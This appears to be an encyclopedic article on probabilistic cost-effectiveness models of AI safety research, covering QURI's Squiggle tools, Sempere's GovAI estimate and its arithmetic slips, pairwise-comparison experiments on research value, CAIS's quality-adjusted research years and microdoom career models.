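# Probabilistic cost-effectiveness models of AI safety research

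## How a probabilistic model puts a value on AI safety work

A cost-effectiveness model calculates how much good a project does per unit of money from stated inputs. Health charities routinely use such models and take many of the numbers from field trials. AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, has little comparable evidence because its benefit would be the absence of a disaster. Some researchers and donors still model it, entering a probability distribution instead of a single number for each uncertain input, so the result is also a distribution. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit based in Berkeley, California, promoted the practice through the software and essays of its founder, Ozzie Gooen, and through estimates by Nuño Sempere, who worked there as a researcher.

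The models use expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A project with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of ten lives. In these models, the value of AI safety work likewise comes from a small change in the probability of an enormous outcome.

A project's value in the model is its counterfactual value, the difference between the world with the project and the world without it. If a second donor would otherwise have funded a laboratory, the first donor's grant may have a counterfactual value near zero, however good the laboratory is. But if a project needs both of its donors, each donor's counterfactual value is the value of the whole project, and adding the two counts it twice. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, avoids this double counting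 but takes much more work to estimate.

Modellers usually value AI safety work by how much it reduces existential risk, the probability of human extinction or another permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. They express reductions in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) or microdooms (one-in-a-million changes in the probability of existential catastrophe), so one basis point equals 100 microdooms. A project that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.99% reduces it by one basis point, and modellers can state that reduction without first deciding how much the future is worth.

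The timing of an estimate also matters. An ex-ante estimate, made before a project starts, averages over everything the project might turn into, while an ex-post estimate, made afterwards, can take into account what it produced. In a September 2022 post, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere asked for ex-post counterfactual values. Sempere chose ex-post values because an ex-ante estimate of something that has already happened is complicated to make and open to hindsight bias, and counterfactual values because estimating Shapley values is "a headache". Even an ex-post figure in this field is far from an observation, because by 2022 an evaluator could see which papers and careers a 2018 grant had led to, but not whether they would ever help to avert a catastrophe.

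### From Guesstimate to Squiggle AI

In 2016, Gooen founded Guesstimate, a spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges as well as numbers. The nonprofit QURI started in 2019, according to its *About* page. Gooen left the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, to work at QURI full time in 2020, the year Sempere joined. Guesstimate suits small models but becomes hard to manage with large ones, so QURI wrote Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with probability distributions, and released an early version in 2022. Squiggle models are plain text, so other people can copy, correct or build on them. The language works out what the modeller's stated beliefs imply when combined. It does not do Bayesian inference, which would revise those beliefs in the light of data.

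Next came Squiggle Hub, a website for writing and sharing these models, and then Squiggle AI, which uses a language model to write the code from a plain-English question. Gooen reported that making a model then took 10 to 30 minutes instead of two or three hours, but warned that the generated estimates tended to be overconfident and that repeated runs on the same question often gave very different results. Development has now stopped. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026), Gooen announced that he was taking an AI safety job at Google DeepMind, which left QURI with no full-time staff and no plans for new software or research. Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub remain online.

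### Monte Carlo sampling

A modeller writes an uncertain quantity in Squiggle as a range, such as "1 to 10". According to the *Squiggle Functions Reference*, "to" creates a lognormal distribution in which the true value has a 90% chance of lying between the two numbers, with a 5% chance of falling on each side. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a bell curve, so the quantity itself has a long tail to the right. For "1 to 10" the median is about 3.2, but the mean is about 4.0 because the very large values in the tail raise it.

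Few combinations of distributions have a simple formula, so the software usually relies on Monte Carlo sampling. In a model that multiplies four uncertain probabilities, the computer draws one value at random from each distribution, say 0.04, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.01, multiplies them to get 0.000072, and stores the result. The next draw might be 0.25, 0.4, 0.92 and 0.08, which gives 0.00736, about a hundred times as much. After a thousand or more rounds, the stored results form a distribution. Their average estimates the expected value, and the 90% interval runs between the values 5% of the way from each end of the sorted results.

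### The GovAI estimate

Sempere's 2022 post was mainly about an experiment in comparing grants with one another, but it also contained a small model that follows a project step by step to its effect on existential risk. The project was GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford. Sempere put "some very quick numbers" on one path from GovAI's published account of how its work might matter. In this path, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work, arrives before 2030, the developer is DeepMind, in Britain, and GovAI's influence there makes a good outcome more likely. Sempere ran the calculation first with point estimates and then with distributions. The two right-hand columns below follow from those distributions.

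| Input | Point estimate | 90% interval | Mean of the distribution | Share of the result's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9.0% | 33% |
| It happens in Britain, if so | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25.1% | 7% |
| DeepMind is the developer, if so | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89.0% | 0.1% |
| Rise in the chance that it goes well | 5 points (from 50% to 55%) | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.6 points | 60% |

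With the point estimates, the reduction in existential risk is 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or 0.162% (16.2 basis points). Sempere gave 0.081%, exactly half of that. The most likely explanation is that Sempere also multiplied by the initial 50% chance of a good outcome. That factor does not belong in the product, because the 0.05 already represents the increase from 50% to 55%.

In the version with distributions, Sempere's code cuts off lognormal values outside the range from 0 to 1, since a probability can't exceed 1. According to a comment in the code, beta distributions would have been a better choice because they stay within that range. The table gives the four means after the cut. Because the code draws the inputs independently, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, which is 0.090 × 0.251 × 0.890 × 0.0259, or about 0.00052 (0.052%). Sempere reported 0.52%.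 A misplaced decimal point would explain this tenfold gap, but random sampling would not, since the average of a thousand draws would typically be off by around 12%.

Correcting both slips reverses the comparison. Sempere wrote that the distributions gave a result about six times as high as the point estimates, and that a difference of around one order of magnitude should not be surprising. With the corrected figures, the distributions give a result about a third as high as the point estimates. Most of that drop comes from the last input, where Sempere had a change of mind while writing the range, according to another comment in the code. The original value of five points is near the top of the new range, and only about one draw in eight exceeds it. If the distributions had kept the point estimates as their means, the expected value would not have changed.

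The post later puts a dollar value on a risk reduction of 0.72%, which matches neither result. Sempere concluded that GovAI looked like an outstanding opportunity if the estimate was right. That conclusion would still hold after all three corrections, because at the price of risk reduction used in the post, even a 0.052% reduction is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than GovAI's budget.

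Sempere argued for this kind of model because its parts are explicit, so other people can scrutinise and challenge them. The slips support this argument. A reader with the inputs can find each one in a few minutes and see how much it matters, whereas a grantmaker's remark that GovAI seemed "very valuable" could have hidden an equally large mistake permanently. But someone still has to check the multiplication. When forecasters discussed Sempere's estimate, they debated the model's inputs and structure and took the printed 0.081% as given.

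### Which input drives the result

The corrected mean of 0.052% comes from a very wide distribution. The median is about 0.011%, and the 90% interval runs from roughly 0.0006% to 0.2%, a factor of more than 300. Only about one draw in five exceeds the mean, and the top 5% of draws account for around half of it. The expected value therefore depends heavily on draws in which several inputs are high at once.

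Taking logarithms shows how much each input contributes to the width of the result. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and if the factors are independent, the variances of those logarithms add up, so each input accounts for a definite share of the total variance. That share depends on the ratio of the top of the input's range to the bottom. The ratio is 100 for GovAI's effect on the chance of a good outcome, 30 for the arrival of AGI, 5 for Britain and 1.25 for DeepMind, which gives the shares in the last column of the table. More research on whether DeepMind would be the British developer would barely have narrowed the result.

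Sempere had picked out the same input by eye, calling the five-point improvement the "key number". The evidence for it was thin, resting mostly on the fact that Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. Sempere took this as a promising sign that the group could place people where safety decisions get made, but called this way of estimating very crude and could imagine a better figure anywhere from below 0.5% to above 5%. At 0.5 points, the product of the point estimates falls from 0.162% to 0.016%. The post suggests breaking the number up further by asking how many people would take part in the relevant decision and how many of them GovAI would have influenced.

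The date of AGI is the most visibly outdated input. In early December 2026, the median forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 29 April 2030. That puts the chance of arrival before 2030 a little under one half, about four times Sempere's 12%. Because the model multiplies its inputs, the result scales in proportion. With 48% in place of 12%, the point estimate rises from 0.162% to about 0.65%, and the mean of the version with distributions rises from 0.052% to about 0.28%. The new input is also uncertain. In late October, the Metaculus median was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036.

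Some forecasters would go higher still. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think an AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. That milestone differs from the one on Metaculus, but the forecast also supports a higher probability of AGI before 2030. Even if AGI by then were certain, however, Sempere's other point estimates would limit the result to 1.35%.

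Updating only one input is also misleading, because the others date from 2022 too. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described Google in August as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies. This suggests that the 30% chance of AGI coming from Britain is too high, though it barely affects the 90% for DeepMind, which applies only if AGI does come from Britain. If the 30% has dropped to 7.5%, that cancels the fourfold rise from the newer AGI forecast.

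Eli Lifland, the lead author of that 2026 forecast, had commented on drafts of Sempere's post and objected to the GovAI estimate when it came out. He thought it was too optimistic, and trusted it even less than most quick calculations because it left out field-building, which means drawing people into AI governance, training them and helping them into careers. Lifland thought this was GovAI's main route to impact, and believed GovAI thought so too. Sempere replied by quoting the passage about the key number, which ranged from below 0.5% to above 5%, and said the "handwavy" estimate was still meaningful.

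The reply addresses the size of GovAI's influence at DeepMind but not its effect through field-building. People whom GovAI trains may end up in Washington or at a rival company, where the factors for Britain and DeepMind do not apply, so a modeller would have to add a separate term for them rather than widen the existing range. Those two factors multiply to 0.27, so field-building would contribute as much as the entire path that Sempere modelled if it raised the chance of a good outcome by 1.35 percentage points wherever AGI was built. Whether 1.35 points is plausible is as hard to judge as whether five points was. Lifland's two criticisms would also change the estimate in opposite directions, because a field-building term would raise a figure that Lifland already considered too high, unless the effect at DeepMind were reduced by more.

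## Valuing research projects by comparing them with one another

The GovAI estimate depended on the increase in the chance that AGI goes well, a number nobody knew how to judge. An evaluator can avoid that number by estimating how many times as valuable one project is as another. This value ratio needs no common unit such as a basis point. In its 2022 experiments, QURI used comparisons to draw out people's judgements. From 2023 it also promoted ratios as a format for storing estimates produced by any method. Sempere pointed out that the format may be useful even if quick comparisons turn out to be a poor way to get the numbers.

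### Six researchers and fifteen documents

In March 2022, Sempere asked six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, to compare the value of 15 documents. QURI published the results in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*. The documents ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's "The Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding text of information theory. An app showed participants two documents at a time, and they entered how many times as valuable the first was as the second. Each participant spent one to two hours on the task. The app's sorting procedure prevented circular rankings, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, and required far fewer answers than the 105 possible pairs. One participant, Gavin Leech, gave 36.

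Sempere set the value of one paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, at 1 and expressed the others as multiples of it. The comparisons usually linked a document to this reference by several routes. In QURI's illustration, B is three times as valuable as X, X is twice as valuable as Y, and Y is ten times as valuable as the reference A, so B is worth 60 times as much as A. A route through another document gives 5 × 4 = 20, and the direct comparison gives 25. Sempere combined the routes with a geometric mean, here the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31. A geometric mean suits ratios because it averages "ten times" and "a tenth" to 1, whereas their ordinary average is about 5.

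The geometric mean gives a chain of three judgements as much weight as a single direct one, although every extra judgement adds error. Jonas Moss proposed a regression instead. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, took the logarithm of each stated ratio, which turns it into a difference:

log(stated ratio of *i* to *j*) = β*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ* + error

Here β*ᵢ* is the logarithm of document *i*'s value, and the reference document has a β of zero. The regression finds the values that minimise the sum of squared errors. In QURI's illustration, the chain of three judgements gets a third of the weight of the direct comparison, the chain of two gets half, and the answer drops from 31 to about 28. The method works as long as the comparisons link all the documents, so it can handle circular comparisons and repeated questions.

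The participants often contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's answers along one chain of comparisons implied that one document was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another, but Yagudin put the ratio at 33 when comparing the two directly. Leech had taken particular care to be consistent, but two chains of comparisons between the same pair of documents gave ratios of 10 and 50,000.

The typical size of the errors in Moss's regression measures how inconsistent each person was. For five of the six participants, a typical answer differed from the best-fitting ratio by a factor of between 2.4 and 2.8. With errors of that size, about one in seven chains of three judgements would differ from a direct answer by at least as much as Yagudin's did, so Yagudin's contradiction is roughly what ordinary noise would produce. Leech's typical error was a factor of nine, but it fell to 2.4 when Moss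 removed four answers. Moss advised participants not to aim for consistency, because working out each answer from earlier ones makes the errors depend on one another, and the regression can then no longer average them out.

The participants also differed in how far apart they placed the best and worst documents. Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and Leech's 12.6, with an average of 7.6 across the group. One commenter defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between the book *Superintelligence* and a stub of a wiki page: the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue over 1,000 times less important and contained 1,000 times fewer new points. Another cited an essay arguing that charities within one field probably differ by less than a factor of five. That essay was about good done per dollar, and a stub costs almost nothing to write, so the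 two claims conflict less than they appear to.

Sempere had hoped to build a unit of research value from the group's combined answers, but became more sceptical after seeing how much they varied. Moss, working from the same data, was "impressed by the level of agreement". On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the logarithms of the six participants' values scored 0.70 overall and between 0.40 and 0.91 for pairs of participants. These scores measure disagreement relative to the spread of the items' values, and almost anyone would put Shannon's paper far above a forum comment. The same errors would produce much lower scores on a narrower set of documents. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) found, in a large database of peer reviews, that the person judging can matter more than the work in ordinary research assessment.

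Some of the disagreement arose because participants were unsure whether "value" meant counterfactual value, Shapley value or the total value of the work. For Shannon's paper, the counterfactual value depends on how soon someone else would have invented information theory. Moss pooled all six participants' answers and still found a 95% confidence interval for that paper of 44 to 10,740 times the reference.

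### Nine AI safety grants

Sempere's second experiment, in September 2022, used more similar items and a more precise question. The items were nine AI safety grants made in 2018 by Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. They included scholarships for two students, a $1.1 million fellowship programme and the Oxford grant that supported GovAI. Leech, Yagudin, Gooen and Jaime Sevilla took part again, joined by Daniel Filan and an anonymous sixth person. They estimated ratios of the grants' ex-post counterfactual value, as ranges instead of single numbers.

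Five of the participants made their estimates in two ways, using the comparison app and a tree of comparisons. In the tree, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher. The top of the tree was a reduction in existential risk, and one participant estimated the reduction from a year of Christiano's work at 0.03%, or 300 microdooms.

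For each of the nine grants, each of the five participants had two 90% intervals, which made 45 pairs. In 19 of the pairs (42%), the two intervals did not overlap. One participant had one such pair and another had six. When two intervals for the same quantity do not overlap, at least one must have missed the true value. A well-calibrated estimator's intervals miss 10% of the time, so at most 20% of the pairs should have failed to overlap. Sempere also thought the intervals were too narrow, with many spanning only one order of magnitude. A possible reason was that the instructions did not make clear whether participants should estimate a grant's actual value or its expected value, which is usually less uncertain.

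About a month later, the participants discussed the grants for an hour and then divided roughly 100 points among them. This time their intervals mostly overlapped. For the Oxford grant, one participant's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and another's from −16 to 54, while the other four had lower bounds between 20 and 48 and upper bounds between 90 and 233. All six ranges include the values from 48 to 54, but the widest would overlap with almost any answer. The participants had also just heard one another's views, and all had read a briefing in which Sempere gave some of his own opinions of the grants. Sempere called the convergence a weak positive signal of accuracy, since people may agree because they have shared what they know or because of social pressure. A separate group working independently could have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but Sempere did not recruit one.

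The rankings were more informative than the widths of the ranges. Many participants gave most of the value to one grant and almost none to several others. Before the discussion, one participant gave 71 of the 100 points to the Oxford grant, over three times the runner-up's share. The exercise took an estimated 20 to 40 hours of people's time, or about three to five hours per grant. At that rate, roughly one full-time worker could cover all the grants made within effective altruism each year, which Sempere guessed numbered 300 to 1,000. Sempere concluded that quick comparisons could help with minor decisions, but for important ones recommended explicit models of the path to impact, like the one for GovAI.

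### What does a 5% improvement mean?

A later survey had more respondents and covered things that were much less alike. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment to value various goods in units of one extra technical researcher graduating from a training programme. He received 61 responses and excluded 11, mostly from people who had failed a comprehension question. The median answer for one good, $1 million for a capable grantmaker, implied that a researcher was worth $125,000.

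A commenter found other implications of the medians absurd. They implied that improving US AI policy by 5% was worth as much as giving a good grantmaker $8.1 million, or gaining 32.5 makers of good explanatory videos. The commenter thought respondents were greatly undervaluing a government that could bind every leading laboratory. Alexander mostly agreed, but noted that influential think tanks were asking for only $2 million to $5 million, so $8 million might plausibly buy such an improvement.

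Alexander's survey defined "5%" as moving the centre of the range of possible policies from the 50th percentile to the 55th, by the respondent's own idea of a good outcome. Another person objected that "5%" was badly defined, and that the improvement would be tiny if it meant 5% of the government's current competence on AI risk, which this person put close to zero. After hearing the survey's definition, the objector still preferred the video makers, seeing little difference between policies at those two percentiles. So two people could agree on how much good policy matters and still give very different ratios, because they disagreed about how much a move of five percentiles would change policy.

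The exchange rates that readers worked out from the survey had another weakness. Respondents had compared each good only with the researcher, so readers compared other goods with each other by dividing their medians, which don't show which answers came from the same person. Suppose three people value one good at 1, 10 and 100 researchers, and another at 2, 100 and 5. The medians are 10 and 5, which makes the first good look twice as valuable, although two of the three people ranked it lower.

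### Relative value functions

Lists of distributions have the same gap. In May 2023, QURI proposed filling it with relative value functions. A relative value function is a program that takes any two items and returns the ratio of their values as a distribution. QURI writes it as `fn(id1, id2) => distribution`, where id1 and id2 are the items' names.

Suppose that paper A is worth 0.01 to 100 microdooms (90% interval), a wide range because nobody knows how much this kind of research reduces risk. Paper B tackles the same problem better and is worth 2 to 4 times as much as A, or roughly 0.03 to 290 microdooms. A reader who had only the two ranges in microdooms and treated them as independent would calculate that the ratio of B to A was about 0.004 to 1,900 and that A had a 40% chance of being the better paper, even though the modeller was almost certain that B was better.

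The difference comes from *k*. It affects both papers equally, so it cancels out when one paper's value is divided by the other's. In Squiggle, the modeller stores *k* as a set of random draws and uses the same draws for both papers. If one draw of *k* is 0.3 and the multiplier is 3, A is worth 0.3, B is worth 0.9 and the ratio of B to A is 3. If the program drew *k* again for B and got 20, B would be worth 60 and the ratio would be 200.

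Comparing projects directly is useful because donors often choose between similar ones. Two people may disagree by a factor of 1,000 about the value of interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of AI models, and still agree that one interpretability project is three times as valuable as another. A function that gives the relative value of any two projects preserves that agreement. Separate teams can also value different sets of projects and then combine their functions using any project that appears in both sets.

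A single ratio does not work when research may have no value or do harm, for instance by helping developers build dangerous systems sooner. The table gives four possible outcomes for two papers, in microdooms averted.

| Value of A | Value of B | Ratio of B to A | Better paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | B |
| −2 | −6 | 3 | A |
| 0 | 1 | undefined | B |
| 0.01 | −1 | −100 | A |

A ratio of 3 can mean that B does three times as much good as A or three times as much harm. Values of A near zero produce enormous ratios that are little help in judging B. Sempere had run into a related problem with the 2018 grants, where estimates that were sometimes positive and sometimes negative "wrought havoc" with the geometric mean.

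QURI's remedy is to return the two values as a joint distribution instead of dividing one by the other. Each draw is a pair, such as 2 and 6 or −2 and −6, which preserves the signs and avoids division by zero. Only the proportions matter, so 5 and 8 mean the same as 50 and 80. The same format can cover a whole list of items. Modellers must take a position on whether an item is good or bad, which a single ratio lets them avoid. Two people who agree that one project has three times the effect of another, but disagree about whether both are harmful, would give the same single ratio but joint distributions with opposite signs.

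In the comments, David Johnston questioned whether the table of ratios was anything more than a "visualisation" of a utility function, which assigns a value to every outcome. If a single set of values determines every cell, the table adds no information. Gooen agreed, provided that the utility function comes with the joint distribution of its values, but said the practical problem was how to store that distribution. People rarely record how their estimates are correlated, and without ratios, several people working on one model would first have to agree on a common scale.

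Johnston is right mathematically, because anyone who saved every draw for papers A and B in microdooms could recover the ratio of 2 to 4 exactly. Gooen's reply about convenience is persuasive because almost nobody publishes the draws. But Johnston also observed that estimating the joint distribution is the hard part, and a format cannot help with that, since someone still has to judge that B is worth 2 to 4 times A. Calculating every ratio from the same variables in code also removes a useful warning sign. The program can never give 400 by one route and 33 by another, even if the judgements that went into it are unreliable.

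### Asking language models for the ratios

People may not have the patience to supply thousands of ratios. The 2023 proposal suggested that language models might help write relative value functions or write them entirely. By mid-2025, Gooen was considering a simpler experiment that would start with rankings, because relative value functions would need costly software and asking a model for a project's value in dollars would combine too many uncertainties in one number. Contestants would rank 20 to 100 pieces of work by expected value and could add a written defence. A language model would read all the entries and produce its own ranking, and the contestant whose ranking was closest to it would win a cash prize.

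Gooen expected the model's valuations to be mediocre at first, but chose the model over human judges partly because judges could easily double the cost. Another weakness is that the design rewards contestants for predicting or persuading the model, whether or not they are right. Gooen acknowledged the underlying difficulty that evaluations are harder to settle than forecasts. An estimate of a blog post's usefulness can't be checked later against anything like the official statistics that settle a GDP forecast.

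Researchers have tested language models against human reviewers. *Just Ask the Model* gave GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, the same instructions as the expert reviewers of 60 working papers in economics and social science. The model's rankings of overall quality agreed with those of a human reviewer at least as well as two human reviewers agreed with each other. A model may therefore be able to serve as an extra reviewer at little cost. But the reviewers were judging quality, and a good paper can have little counterfactual value if someone else was about to publish the same result. Models may also be better at comparing papers than at scoring them. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* reports that Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models compare manuscripts in pairs, and that this worked significantly better than traditional ratings.

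QURI took some steps in this direction. In February 2025, its *$300 Fermi Model Competition* offered a prize for the best Fermi estimate, a quick calculation from rough inputs, with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the judges. Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen* page lists a 2026 project to have language models evaluate documents about longtermist (far-future-focused) strategy and priorities. The page describes Gooen's main project as LongtermWiki, a knowledge base of organisations, debates and track records in AI safety.

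## Estimating the impact of organisations and programmes in a common unit

Value ratios work best between similar projects, but a donor choosing among a think tank, a fellowship and a research laboratory would like one unit for all three. Sempere looked for such a unit in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (June 2021), which reviews twelve groups concerned with humanity's long-term future. Sempere had initially expected the evaluations to resemble a far more uncertain version of the work of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that estimates how much its recommended health charities spend to save a life.

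Uncertainty does not by itself prevent a comparison between organisations. In Sempere's illustration, organisation A produces between 1 and 1,000,000 units of good from a given amount of resources, and organisation B produces between 0.01 and 1,000. The ranges overlap, but a donor should still choose A. If the ranges are 90% intervals of independent lognormal distributions, A produces more good than B about 85% of the time.

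Those ranges were hard to produce because someone would have had to put numbers on the open questions about each organisation and then convert its output into the common unit. Sempere considered three options for the unit but settled on none of them. The first was a "quality-adjusted research project", but projects in different fields lead to different outcomes. The second was the "microtopia", a millionth of the value of an ideal future. The third was to compare each group with the least valuable grant that Open Philanthropy was still willing to make.

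In a partial estimate for LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers publish, Sempere treated 100 votes on posts as equal to two weeks of a researcher's time. The 40,000 votes cast in 2020 then came to about 17 researcher-years, from a staff of around six. However, this method credits the site even with posts that the writers would have published elsewhere. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, mostly measured changes in people's career plans, which it thought captured only a minority of its value, but Sempere had found that scaling up from a measurable part to the whole led to large errors.

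Sempere advised against using the evaluations for real decisions and reported the number of known errors in two earlier ones. A review of 24 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund had two significant mistakes and about six minor ones. An assessment of ten prize-winning forum posts had significant errors in at least three.

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), one of the twelve groups, researches foods that people could produce if, for example, a nuclear war blocked out the sun. It already had its own Guesstimate model, which gave about 95% confidence that an extra dollar spent on such foods would do more good than one spent on AI risk. With Sempere's inputs, the same model gave about 50%. Sempere disagreed strongly with ALLFED about how likely cost overruns were and how much its work would help in a disaster.

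A fall from 95% to 50% in the chance that food work is more valuable than AI work can reflect a hundredfold disagreement about their relative value. If the ratio of food work's value to AI work's is lognormal, with a 90% interval from a hundredth of the median to a hundred times the median, then a 95% chance implies a median ratio of 100, and a 50% chance implies a median of 1. Sempere called the 95% untrustworthy, but also took the 50% as a sign that the case for ALLFED's cause was more robust than one might have thought, since it survived much more sceptical inputs.

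### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, tried a narrower unit that measures the amount of research instead of its effect on the world. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines a quality-adjusted research year (QARY) as a year of work, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, stays in the AI profession, and studies a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to cause errors).

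Other work counts for more or less. CAIS valued a professor's time at ten times a scientist's, and an engineer's or doctoral student's at a tenth. It considered research on trojans, hidden behaviours planted in a model, ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. For each participant in a programme, the model adds up a career of up to 60 years:

QARYs = *s* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *δ*(*t*) *q*(*t*) d*t*

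Here *s* is the weight for the type of researcher and *a* is the researcher's ability. The other factors vary over time: *h* is the amount of research labour, *r* its relevance, *p* the researcher's productivity, *δ* the discount for later work and *q* the probability that the researcher is still working in AI. Cost-effectiveness is the number of QARYs with the programme minus the number without it, divided by the programme's cost in millions of dollars.

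In CAIS's simplest example, a $200,000 programme turns ten undergraduates towards adversarial robustness. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist and would then work for 58 years, so each contributes 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The programme gains 11.6 in total, or 58 per $1 million. The full model gave these results for real programmes and two hypothetical grants to individuals:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
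|---|---|---|---|
| Safety social at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize contest | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One year of a talented scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Five years of a talented doctoral student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
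| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

The social scores highest because it cost only about $15 per guest, which implies around 350 guests. CAIS assumed that the guests' later research would become slightly more relevant, by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 on a scale where adversarial robustness scores 1 and trojans score 10. This is roughly equivalent to two to four of the 350 guests moving from irrelevant topics to trojans for the rest of their careers. If no guest's research became more relevant, the estimate of 29,000 would fall to zero. CAIS based its inputs on surveys of practitioners and its own staff's judgement. It did not conclude that socials should replace workshops, because a social has little room for more funding.

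Readers also questioned the two grants to individuals, asking how one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 years. CAIS had assumed someone with ten times the average ability, working on a topic with ten times the relevance, which makes 100 before the other adjustments. But a reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* found every ability setting in the published code equal to one, and asked where the tenfold ability came from. The model must apply it somewhere, since a year of work on trojans at average ability could yield at most 10 QARYs. With average ability, the scientist would score 17 QARYs per $1 million instead of 170, and the student group would go from slightly worse than the scientist to eight times better.

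The discount for later work has an even larger effect on student programmes. CAIS discounted research by 20% for each year it is delayed, because people who enter a young field early can shape its growth. At that rate, a research year today is worth six research years eight years from now, about when a third-year undergraduate would finish a doctorate. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, because it could use more advanced models, a research year today would be worth only 0.23 of a research year then, which is lower by a factor of 26.

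CAIS called the inputs "first-pass guesses" and said it had not discussed the Atlas inputs with the fellowship's main organisers. It intended the models to support decisions, not determine them. The unit also counts only research. A year of lobbying counts as zero QARYs, so CAIS's method could not score most of what GovAI does.

### Microdooms and the value of a career

A microdoom model takes the step that CAIS avoided, from people to risk. One simple version from 2023 assumes that every doubling of the AI safety workforce removes the same amount of existential risk. If *N* is the ideal workforce and *R* the total reduction it would achieve, a workforce of *n* achieves

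*R* × ln(*n*) / ln(*N*)

and one more worker adds about *R* / (*n* × ln *N*). The model used a workforce of 350, an ideal of 100,000 and a reduction of 20 percentage points, which is 200,000 microdooms. An added career then averts 200,000 / (350 × 11.5), or just under 50. The published figure is 49.

The result depends on the workforce size from which the 20-point reduction is measured. The formula starts from a workforce of roughly zero, so the first 350 people account for ln(350) / ln(100,000) = 51% of the benefit, or 10.2 of the 20 points. If the 20 points are instead the gain still available from growing the field from 350 people to 100,000, the divisor becomes ln(100,000 / 350), about 5.7, and an added career averts 101 microdooms. Both readings fit the phrase "a 20-point reduction", but their estimates differ by a factor of two.

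A companion model divided a 10-point reduction in risk among the 350 people already in the field, which gives an average of 286 microdooms each, nearly six times the 49 estimated for the next person to join. The two figures are compatible because, on a logarithmic curve, the average contribution is ln(*n*) times the marginal one, and ln(350) is 5.9. The companion model also assumed that a tenth of the people do 90% of the good, so its median worker averts only 31 microdooms. The marginal figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to join the field, and it has fallen since 2023. By September 2025 the field had about 1,100 full-time workers, for which the same formula gives 16 microdooms per added career.

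In 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania published a calculator that converts the value of an AI safety career into donations to GiveWell's charities. Its default chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%, and each doubling of all the safety research ever done cuts that risk by 5%. The career adds 1.7 productivity-adjusted years to a total of about 15,000, and 30% of its effect is counterfactual. With 90 billion present and future people at stake, and at $4,000 per life saved, the calculator valued the career at $13.6 million. Since AGI might soon make the donations redundant or cut short the lives they save, matching the career's value would take donations of about $5.1 million a year until AGI arrives.

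Those inputs multiply to about $6.8 million, half the published total. The 90 billion already includes a 50% chance that a catastrophe would be permanent, and leaving that factor out of the final multiplication would explain the gap.

A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety found a much larger error. The calculator attributed its 0.75% to the group, whose 2022 estimate had been 25%. Using 25% would multiply the career's value by 33. The student had also cited a "January 2026" AGI forecast from Samotsvety that did not exist; the real one dated from January 2023. The student could not say where the 0.75% had come from, but had been using the language model Claude to find sources and had probably not checked the figure. The student left the post up as an example of what sceptical assumptions imply, and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too.

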